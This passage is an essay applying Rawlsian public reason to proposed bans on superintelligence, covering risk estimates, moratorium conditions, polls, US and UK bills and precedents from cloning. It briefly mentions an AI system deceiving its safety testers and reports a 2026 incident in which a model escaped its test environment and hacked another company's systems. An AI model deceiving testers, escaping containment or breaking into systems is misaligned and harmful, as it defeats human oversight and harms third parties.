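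Some supporters of superintelligence have an equally comprehensive view. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who later shared the Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. The writer Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. People who think this way could see the end of human rule as a triumph, much as parents can be glad when their children surpass them.

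This argument depends on a belief about what the universe is for, even though it isn't religious. It also badly fails the test of reciprocity. Nobody can expect other citizens, as free and equal people, to accept their own replacement because something better would come after them.

Other people care most about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In a 2003 article, Bostrom argued that if all those lives count, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. The future might last so long that losing a few centuries would hardly matter. Rawls's view of society as lasting indefinitely provides a public reason to protect future generations, but not to create as many happy people as possible. If one policy would lead to ten billion people in each generation and another to ten trillion, political values give no reason to prefer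 the larger number.

Excluding comprehensive reasons therefore does not settle whether to build superintelligence, because both sides would lose some arguments and keep strong ones. In the abortion debate, by contrast, excluding the moral status of the fetus leaves one side with almost no arguments, if Williams is right.

### Estimates that experts dispute

Rawls limited both the values and the evidence that citizens may use in public reason. In a passage that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote, he allowed appeals to common sense and to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial." He excluded elaborate economic theories, for example, when experts dispute them. Estimates of the risk from superintelligence are at least as controversial as those theories.

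Taken literally, this rule would exclude Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, the experts' 10%, Bostrom's 1,400 years, and any assurance that superintelligence will be safe. Citizens could agree that survival and health matter but could not discuss how superintelligence would affect either.

On a more workable reading, citizens may not present a disputed estimate as settled science, but they may reason from the fact that experts disagree. Rawls did not discuss such a case, but this reasoning uses only facts that people on both sides accept, namely that experts disagree and that nobody has shown how to make a superintelligence safe. Governments already make decisions on this basis when they require a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

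Citizens should still be careful with the numbers. *Cognitive Comparability* describes a survey in which AI researchers predicted the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer ranged from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s depending on how the question was worded. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers gave 2047. If wording can move a predicted date by a decade, a figure such as 10% for human extinction is better understood as a summary of opinion than a measurement.

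Evidence could at least improve these estimates of catastrophic risk, whereas no laboratory result could show how much respect a ten-week fetus deserves. In one of Bostrom's models, which includes safety tests, a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test nine times in ten, and a system with a 20% chance passes eight times in ten. One pass would therefore do little to settle a disagreement between people who hold those two estimates. But someone who had put the risk at 95% would have trouble explaining a long series of passes, unless she thought the system was deceiving its testers.

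The most informative tests would probably need a nearly finished system, so the people who most fear superintelligence would have to permit most of the work to learn whether their fear was justified. The minority on President Bush's bioethics council had a similar complaint about the proposed pause in research cloning. But the embryos they wanted to study could hurt nobody, whereas a dangerous AI system might do harm during the test.

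Better risk estimates might not end the argument about benefits either. Bostrom concedes that effective anti-aging medicine developed without superintelligence would justify waiting much longer, but he does not estimate how likely such medicine is.

Suppose, though, that everyone agreed that superintelligence carried a 10% risk and would bring a cure for aging. Under Bostrom's simpler models, it would be best to launch at once, but many people would still call that reckless. Both sides would appeal to health and survival and differ only in how they weighed them. This looks like one of Rawls's stand-offs, which a vote could legitimately settle.

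### Whether the ban or the building needs the justification

A ban on superintelligence would coerce the companies that want to build it, but without a ban, those companies could expose everyone else to a risk that almost nobody has agreed to. *Cognitive Comparability* reports that prominent researchers think building superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity would be an impermissible imposition.

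Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on this point. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, and her refusal doesn't stop her neighbor from having it. A launch would affect everyone, including people who had refused. A ban would also leave no way to opt out, even for a patient dying of cancer whom the technology might have saved. Rawls could tell Catholics that they did not have to exercise a right to abortion, but nobody could give a similar answer to people who object to the launch or to the ban.

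On the consensus view, both banning superintelligence and permitting it need a public justification. A legislature that permits companies to build it also protects their data centers and enforces their contracts, so it too exercises political power. Rawls accepted a general presumption against restricting what people do without sufficient reason, but he gave special priority only to a list of basic liberties. That list did not include private ownership of the means of production, and it probably does not include a company's freedom to train a superintelligence. A patient's interest in a cure is therefore a much better reason against a ban than a company's interest in its project.

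The convergence view gives each person something like a veto, so its result depends more on which actions are assumed to need justification. If only the ban counts as coercion, anyone with a good enough reason to prefer no ban can veto it, possibly including a believer in worthy successors. If building superintelligence also counts as coercion, or as a harm that needs the same kind of justification, a Catholic who accepts Leo's account of humanity can instead veto building it.

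| | If the ban needs justifying | If building needs justifying |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus view | Survival is a shared reason for the ban | Medicine is a shared reason for building |
| Convergence view | One person with sufficient reason to object can defeat the ban | One person with sufficient reason to object can defeat the building |

On the convergence view, whichever side has to justify itself will almost certainly lose. The consensus view seems to have a considerable advantage for a decision on which unanimity is impossible, because each side can offer admissible reasons for citizens to weigh and vote on.

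Convergence theorists could answer that everyone has reason to accept a general rule against exposing others to a serious risk of death without their consent, and that a ban on superintelligence merely applies this rule. But people accept some imposed risks, such as those from traffic and aircraft, so the rule must specify how much risk is acceptable. Citizens who disagree about the risk from superintelligence would disagree about whether it exceeded that limit.

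It seems fair to ask the builders of superintelligence to show that the risk is acceptable, and to ask supporters of a ban to show why it should last as long as they propose. If a launch caused extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, whereas the survivors of a mistaken ban could repeal it. But repeal would not help people who had died during the ban and whom superintelligence could have saved. About 62 million people die each year at the present rate, though superintelligence would not save all of them even if it worked.

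### Artificial persons and the fetus

A superintelligence might itself have moral status. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could be a person without being sentient, considering Rawls's two moral powers in turn.

A sense of justice requires a person to act from fair principles, not merely comply with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that this need not involve an inner conviction, because Rawls wanted to exclude people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them, as the parties to a modus vivendi do. Training could in principle give an AI system a disposition to keep to fair terms even when breaking them would benefit it, whether or not the system felt anything.

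A conception of the good is a set of aims and attachments that one can revise, and it need not be about feelings. An artist may devote her life to her work without caring whether it makes her happy, and Rawls would not have said she was wrong about her own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an AI system could likewise aim at scientific knowledge and do better or worse by that standard.

They object to the obvious response, a rule that persons must be sentient, because people disagree deeply about what sentience is and which beings have it. The rule would therefore bring a contested doctrine into a conception designed to avoid such doctrines. They also imagine AI systems that work alongside humans, obey the principles of justice and help create society's wealth. They argue that humans could not be offering these systems fair terms of cooperation by telling them that, without feelings,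 "you may put in but you cannot take out."

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not discuss the fetus, but Williams argues that citizens who leave contested doctrines aside must give no weight to its life, even shortly before birth. By similar reasoning, citizens might have to accept a machine with no inner life as an equal. Many people would reject both conclusions. Leo denies in his encyclical that AI systems have consciousness or a moral conscience, and about a dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI legal personhood. Williams thought each unacceptable result made it harder to remain loyal to public reason, and having to accept such a machine as an equal would be another unacceptable result.

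Rawls treated undeveloped capacities as sufficient so that children would be included, and Finnis extends the idea to embryos. If potential is enough, a half-trained network that will acquire both moral powers might count too. George and Wolfe could answer that an embryo directs its own growth, whereas engineers have to train a network. The difference is real, but to explain why it matters morally, they would need a theory of natural development that other citizens may reject.

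In their argument for artificial persons, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say they think an AI system that reliably acts as a fair citizen would have everything political personhood requires. But a citizen who believes the system is not conscious will find this as contentious as any theory of sentience, and giving the system a vote would reduce the weight of hers. The system might also copy itself, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that no one knows how many votes the copies should have.

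Superintelligence makes the problem worse. Rawls assumed that people are similar enough in ability that no one can dominate all the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this assumption would hold even for AI systems of roughly human ability, since such systems could multiply and would not age. It plainly would not hold for a system that far outperformed everyone. They therefore want to rethink what such different kinds of persons would owe one another, rather than simply extend human rights to AI.

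If a superintelligence had both moral powers, it could claim an equal share of political power, and citizens would have to either share power or deny the system its rights. Nobody has to make that choice yet, because no artificial person exists. Abortion disputes concern a fetus that already exists, whereas refusing to create an artificial person wrongs nobody. The possibility of artificial persons is therefore a reason for caution about building them. Citizens could avoid the conflict by not building such a system, or by building one without the two powers, if that is possible. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a wide range of political and civil organizations endorsed, calls for AI systems that do not deserve personhood.

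### Where abortion is a useful comparison

Disagreement about the risk from superintelligence is mostly about facts, unlike disagreement about abortion. Someone who opposes superintelligence because she puts the risk of extinction at 50% could change her mind if good evidence lowered her estimate to one in a million. George already accepts the same embryology as his opponents, so more embryological evidence would not change his mind about abortion.

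The disputes also differ in who is at risk. Pregnancy burdens one woman, and abortion ends the life of a fetus that cannot speak for itself. A superintelligence catastrophe would kill both the people building the technology and their critics, and both groups include people who will need the better medicine it might bring. Their odds and the time they have left differ, but each group has some reason to take the other's concern seriously.

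The dispute over humanity's place is much more like the one over abortion. A Catholic who thinks no machine may replace beings made in God's image disagrees with someone who would welcome machines as humanity's worthy successors about what gives a life its value, and no safety test could settle that. Each would see the other's preferred law as a grave wrong. But they can leave this argument to the background culture as long as considerations of survival, health and self-government are enough for citizens to decide what the law should be.

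That would be harder once an AI system existed that might have the two moral powers. People would then disagree about whether deleting it was killing, and those who thought it was would not be satisfied just because they didn't have to delete one themselves.

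## Proposed bans on superintelligence and the conditions for lifting them

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include people who would never agree about humanity's place in the universe. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the idea has "strong public buy-in." This prohibition is therefore a moratorium with a consensus condition.

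Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories to the call who rarely appear together. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that builds advanced models, also signed, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

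Their comments suggest that they expect different things from the ban. Bengio wrote about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence," so he seems to think development could go ahead one day. Moore called creating superintelligence immoral and completely unnecessary. The actor Stephen Fry thought it would by definition be a power nobody could understand or control. If so, scientists could never honestly agree that it was safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures.

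### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

In a 1995 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized", meaning that people accept the same outcome without settling which theory justifies it. People can agree to protect endangered species, for example, though some believe in duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, who have to decide cases together and can't settle moral philosophy first. He thought they were often right to say nothing about underlying theories, because they could then work together without rejecting one another's deepest beliefs.

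In Rawls's overlapping consensus, people agree on abstract principles of justice but may still disagree about particular laws, whereas Sunstein's judges agree on the particular case without settling the principles. Sunstein's idea is closer to convergence, but convergence is a test of whether a law is justified, and Sunstein was mostly explaining how people who disagree can still reach decisions.

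Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. Researchers who worried about the harms of existing AI were often at odds with those who worried about much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two camps could cooperate on selected policies that served both, while each kept its own view of what mattered most. Something like this has since happened with the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its endorsers, listed with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), include Bengio, who fears human extinction, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, who is better known for criticizing the power of technology companies. An actors' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed it.

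The Statement's signatories have an incompletely theorized agreement about the present. They all think nobody should build superintelligence now, and none of them had to accept anyone else's reasons. The agreement isn't a compromise, because most of them gave up nothing by signing, though Zhipu's chief executive may have given something up.

They have agreed on much less about the future. Sunstein also described incompletely specified agreements, in which people accept a general formula but disagree about what it requires. Citizens do this when they all support free speech but disagree about whether it protects pornography. The conditions for lifting the ban are this kind of formula. Russell and Moore can both endorse them as long as nobody has to decide whether a particular system meets them.

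Writing a law could also divide the coalition much sooner. Someone would have to enforce a ban, and Bannon, who promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state" in 2017, might oppose creating a federal department to do it.

### The 2015 conditions and the 2025 ones

The organizers of the 2015 gene-editing summit also set one condition about safety and another about agreement. But they wanted to stop only clinical use, whereas the Statement would stop development. Researchers can study edited embryos in a dish without starting a pregnancy. Superintelligence has no obvious equivalent, because a superintelligent system might be dangerous even in a laboratory.

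On safety, the 2015 organizers wanted scientists to resolve the open questions and to weigh the risks against the benefits and the alternatives. The Statement leaves out the benefits and requires scientists to agree that superintelligence will be built safely. A government can find out whether scientists agree without understanding their work, but a whole field can agree and be wrong. The word "will" also makes the condition stricter than it looks, because scientists might agree that a careful team can build superintelligence safely and still doubt that the companies racing to build it will do so safely.

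The conditions about agreement also differ. The 2015 summit's organizers asked for "broad societal consensus," while the Statement asks for "consensus" only among scientists and for "strong buy-in" from the public. A large majority could probably provide strong buy-in even if a determined minority objected. The summit's condition also applied to each proposed use, so a society could have approved editing for one fatal disease and waited to see how the children fared. Superintelligence would be able to do almost anything from the start, so there would be much less room for a small first step.

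Neither group said who would certify that its conditions had been met. Governments could ask their national academies or the UN's scientific panel on AI to certify the scientific condition, but whichever body did so would have to decide which scientists' views count. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that want to build superintelligence, and some of the best-known independent experts have campaigned against it.

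They would also have to decide how much agreement is "broad." Suppose 80% of AI researchers think a design is perfectly safe, and the other 20% think it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The average estimate of the risk is then 2%, which amounts to more than 160 million expected deaths, even though most people would call 80% broad agreement. A sensible threshold would therefore depend on what the dissenters fear as well as their number. This matters less for gene editing, where a mistake would at first harm a few children.

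### What the polls measured

Polls are the most likely way to measure public buy-in, and the Future of Life Institute has published two relevant ones. In the first, a national poll of US adults released with the Statement, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

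Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the Institute funds its publisher, splits the 64% into 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it was shown to be safe and controllable, and 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. Both groups oppose building it now, but the 30% were not asking for the Statement's conditional ban. If they never changed their minds, support for lifting the ban could not rise above 70%.

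Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded from the 5% that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That goes beyond the poll, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want her country to build superintelligence first under sensible rules.

The second poll's question was much closer to the Statement. In February 2026 the pollsters questioned 1,004 likely US voters online, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. According to the Future of Life Institute, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly accept that it "can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Another 9% disagreed, and the remaining 22% did neither. The Statement has "will" where the poll has "can", so the poll's condition is slightly weaker than the one the signatories endorsed.

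People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this statement mentioned safety and public support but not the diseases that superintelligence might cure. A campaign group also published the results. Still, wording alone is unlikely to explain a sixty-point margin. The poll is good evidence that Americans have not given their buy-in to building superintelligence, but weak evidence about what would change their minds.

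### Bills without the conditions

Legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills against superintelligence in September 2026, and neither adopts the Statement's conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, sponsored the American bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

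Sponsors Sanders and Casar explain in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had rules for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

Their definition of superintelligence is far broader than the Statement's. It covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so. As Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out, the bill would also outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions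 and hack into computers. In their press release, the sponsors said that existing models could do both.

Sanders and Casar may not mind outlawing existing models, since they want a pause anyway. But the pause would end once the regulator was ready, while the ban on precursor traits appears to have no such limit, so it could make much of the pause permanent. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and thinks it might win some Republican votes.

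In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill written by the campaign group ControlAI. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Anyone who develops such a system, or runs a project to let AI conduct AI research largely on its own, could be imprisoned for life. Intending "to produce benefits of any kind" would not be a defense, even for a company hoping to cure cancer.

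ControlAI's draft makes the ban on superintelligence permanent, with no clause for lifting it. This was evidently a deliberate choice, because the draft does set a time limit on another restriction. A minister could order a company to stop an activity in an emergency, but the order would expire after six months unless the minister reviewed it and gave Parliament reasons for renewing it.

| Proposal | What would end the ban | Who would decide |
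|---|---|---|
| Statement, 2025 | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| US bill, ban on superintelligence | Repeal | Congress |
| US bill, pause on advanced AI | A working regulator with rules for reviewing models | In practice, the regulator |
| ControlAI's draft for Britain | Repeal | Parliament |

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also asked Burnham to seek a treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on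 superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*), and this one has little chance without the government's support.

The campaign has at least brought the subject into Parliament. Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, secured the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, set for November 19. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reports that Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence."

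### A treaty and a declaration

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, calls for a treaty banning superintelligence in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that governments could enforce it because so few companies can supply what a developer needs. One manufacturer in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only one Dutch company makes. Satellites can also spot the largest data centers. Member countries would police their own companies and use sanctions or export controls against outsiders. Miotti proposes no condition for ending the treaty, and he sees no technical solution in sight that would keep superintelligent systems under human control.

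Governments at the United Nations discussed measures much milder than a ban in September 2026. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing," while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

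The declaration's central demand is another incompletely specified agreement. A government could treat the demand as a reason for a ban if it thinks nobody can control superintelligence, or as permission to continue development if it expects engineers to solve the control problem.

### Whether anyone can say what to ban

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with Tegmark in late 2025. He thought superintelligence was too vague a concept to put in a statute. Ball imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasoned about law better than any lawyer and sped up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous, but he feared that a ban would cover it. The American bill supports his concern, since its list of precursor traits covers systems that people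 already use.

Ball's other main objection concerned the safety condition. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, and under a ban only an officially approved group could do so. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball considered dangerous in itself. He also distrusted appeals to public opinion, and recalled that the framers of the US Constitution feared "raw democratic impulse" and made laws hard to pass. Rawls would have had some sympathy, since people can answer a poll without having public reasons, or any reasons, for their answers.

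Tegmark replied that a law would not have to define superintelligence. Legislators could list the outcomes they wanted to prevent, such as the overthrow of the government, and require companies to convince independent experts that a system would not cause them. Drug companies and nuclear reactor builders already have to make such a case. Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. He said that aviation regulators check specific claims about a plane's parts rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash, and that nobody yet knows which claims about an AI system would show that it was safe. He also expected established industries to use an AI regulator to block competition, for example by demanding that AI cause no job losses.

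Tegmark's proposal is easier to put into practice than the Statement, but it would replace broad scientific consensus with a panel of experts and give the public no say beyond electing the legislators. When Aguirre presented the Institute's demands after the UN meetings, he asked for licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, and did not mention public buy-in either.

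The debate's host, Liron Shapira, concluded that Tegmark and Ball disagreed mainly about how large the risk is. Tegmark put the chance of catastrophe without regulation above 90%. Ball put it at a small fraction of 1%, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot. Ball has changed his mind in response to evidence before. He opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, then supported a narrower one in 2025, partly because new reasoning models had made it seem more plausible that AI could help people make biological weapons.

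Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, answered Miotti in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He denies that AI systems have goals of their own and doubts that they could improve themselves without limit. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Campaigners cite this as proof that companies have lost control. Kaplan points out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and told the model to look for ways to break into systems, and that the model did its task and stopped.

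Legislators have banned things that did not yet exist, contrary to Kaplan's subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Germany outlawed germline editing long before CRISPR, and when Britain set its fourteen-day limit on embryo research, scientists could not yet keep embryos alive in the lab past that point. Kaplan's better argument is that no test distinguishes a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not. Satellites don't solve this problem, because they can't show whether a large data center is training a dangerous model or streaming films.

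People who want to ban superintelligence have not yet agreed on a limit that an inspector could check as easily as the fourteen-day limit on embryo research. Ball's hypothetical system would be illegal under the American bill. The Statement would prohibit it only if it also outperformed people at nearly everything else. The British draft might allow the system to exist, but its owners could go to prison for letting it run their AI research.

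## Whether the biological precedents carry over to superintelligence

Critics of a ban on superintelligence often object that nobody can hold back a useful technology. Supporters answer that the world has already held back two. Their argument goes like this:

1. Humanity has given up human cloning and germline editing, although both are probably within its reach.
2. No world police force made it do so.
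3. Superintelligence is similar to them in the ways that matter.
4. Humanity can therefore give up superintelligence too, without a world police force.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments can set "lines we won't cross" for AI, as they have for nuclear technologies, eugenics and "the bioengineering of humans." An interviewee in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) says that nobody sells human clones, although somebody could make a fortune from a million improved clones of a talented person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) also counts human cloning among existing red lines, but warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore.

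Most of the debate is about the third premise, but the first is also weaker than it looks. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, points out that the world eats hardly any sand. This took no negotiation, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Similarly, there may be no human clones mostly because the technique usually fails and few people want a cloned child. Grace, however, lists human cloning and genetic manipulation among valuable technologies that people have held back, and notes that countries have barely pursued genetic manipulation although it could make them more competitive. But three edited children are growing up in China, and the startup Preventive has $30 million for embryo editing research, so humanity seems to have postponed germline editing rather than given it up.

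The second premise is true, but it helps the argument less than its supporters hope. Aguirre notes that armies have not bred cloned or engineered supersoldiers, but says they "have chosen not to do this, rather than being prevented by others." He admits that the record of preventing major powers from developing something they strongly want "isn't great." His precedent therefore gives much more support to a ban that the United States and China each want for themselves, as his own plan requires, than to one that either country has to impose on the other.

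Cloning shows that confident forecasts can be wrong. According to Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability*, WIRED regularly argued between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was the future and that people ought to get used to it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Nathan Myhrvold, wrote there that fear of clones was "just another form of racism." But nobody put serious money behind these predictions, which is the main difference from predictions about AI.

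### Barnett's replies

The researcher Matthew Barnett has answered the argument from precedent in the most detail. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023), he gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought sustaining such a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. One critic asked him how many human clones had been born in today's world, which has no global police state, and predicted that a taboo like the one on cloning would form around AI.

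Barnett replied that AI differed in six ways. Well-funded companies were already trying to build human-level AI. The payoff would be larger and come sooner. Anyone could cheaply copy a finished system. The hardware had harmless uses that people would not want to ban. Few people found AI disgusting. And the world would probably never agree that AI was dangerous.

The difference in funding has grown since then. Aguirre estimates that the largest companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, several thousand times what Preventive has raised. The threat of a ban also seems to have done little to slow AI releases. Axios noted that OpenAI released a new model on the day in September 2026 when Senator Sanders announced his bill.

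Two years later, Barnett developed his point about the payoff with two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) concede that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" to their view that people cannot forgo a valuable technology. But they think cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country a real advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This is a good reply, because a clone born today would not start work until the late 2040s, whereas a company could sell the services of a superintelligence within weeks of building it.

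They also conclude that full automation is inevitable, but with weaker evidence. Inventors often reach the same idea independently, they note, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on February 14, 1876. This shows that a technology rarely depends on one person, but neither man was trying to hold back. They also cite restrictions that failed, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American controls on encryption. Other people wanted those technologies and had no reason to fear them. A government that thought a superintelligence would kill its owners would have no reason to smuggle one in. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about the benefits of superintelligence, which nobody could enjoy if it killed everyone. The temptation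 to build it therefore depends on the risk, which is what people dispute.

Barnett seems plainly right about copying. He guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, and that training human-level AI would eventually cost about $1 million. Somebody would have to pay for the training only once, because everyone else could copy the result, whereas each further clone would need another egg and another nine-month pregnancy. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counted as close to the frontier in late 2025.

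Barnett's worry that a ban would have to cover the graphics chips in gaming computers now looks weaker. By Aguirre's figures, one of the best gaming cards would need about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ operations, a plausible limit on training. The draft agreement would leave people alone if they owned no more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, specialized AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The gap between gaming hardware and these limits will narrow, however, because the price of a given amount of computing has fallen by about 30% a year.

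The evidence on public feeling is harder to interpret. American polls since 2025 have found large majorities against building superintelligence under present conditions, but people can dislike a future system and still use a chatbot every day. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark said that the Statement's signatories had given him many different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to live on handouts. Religious leaders objected to atheists building a new god. Unlike disgust, all of these except the religious objection are reasons that citizens could offer one another. But arguments about control and wages need a campaign to keep them going, which disgust at cloning did not.

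Barnett's doubt about agreement on the risk has held up well. The draft agreement cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while the majority put the chance lower. By contrast, hardly any biologists in 1997 thought it was safe to clone a child.

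### Technologies that people held back

If cloning is a poor match, other technologies might be better ones. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, has looked for cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Cloning hardly counts, because so few people were tempted by it.

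AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three stronger cases. The first is geoengineering to cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. The second is nuclear power, where safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval.

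AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger used these cases to answer Barnett. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he suggests that someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. In fact, regulators made new plants uneconomical, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger admits that the dates are not quite fair, since a reactor begun in 1973 opened in 2016.

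Heninger also doubts that research simply moves to the country with the loosest rules, because good research needs capital, skilled people and the prospect of profit in one place. Russia and China approved COVID vaccines before Western countries, but their vaccines were less effective. He expects that a long pause would also slow the invention of better algorithms, because money and talent would leave the field. If so, Barnett was wrong to assume that training would keep getting cheaper at the same rate under a ban.

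Heninger and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. Most of Heninger's examples are pauses that have lasted about fifty years. Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might stop AI for that long, but thinks stopping it for a thousand years would require something more drastic. Heninger replies that a police state would not last a thousand years either, unless each new generation believed in it.

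AI Impacts' biggest doubt about applying these lessons to AI is whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue the earlier technologies. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no utility can charge for, whereas AI companies expect to collect most of the value of their systems. The harm from most technologies also grows with the number in use, so two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single superintelligence might endanger everyone. Heninger counts about ten countries with nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them, and treats this as a partial success. A ban on superintelligence would have failed completely if ten countries had it.

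Restraint has also depended on few people. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering research as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke that taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

Biologists have also imposed a moratorium on themselves and then lifted it. In 1974 a committee of American scientists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. In February 1975, 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safeguards under which the work could resume. The Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same place in 2017, and in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, but no leading company paused. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticize both efforts for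 letting experts decide which questions the public could discuss. They also report that in 2000, veterans of the first conference and others concluded that its method would no longer work for biotechnology, because opinion had polarized and too much money was at stake. Opinion about AI has also polarized, and too much money is at stake there as well.

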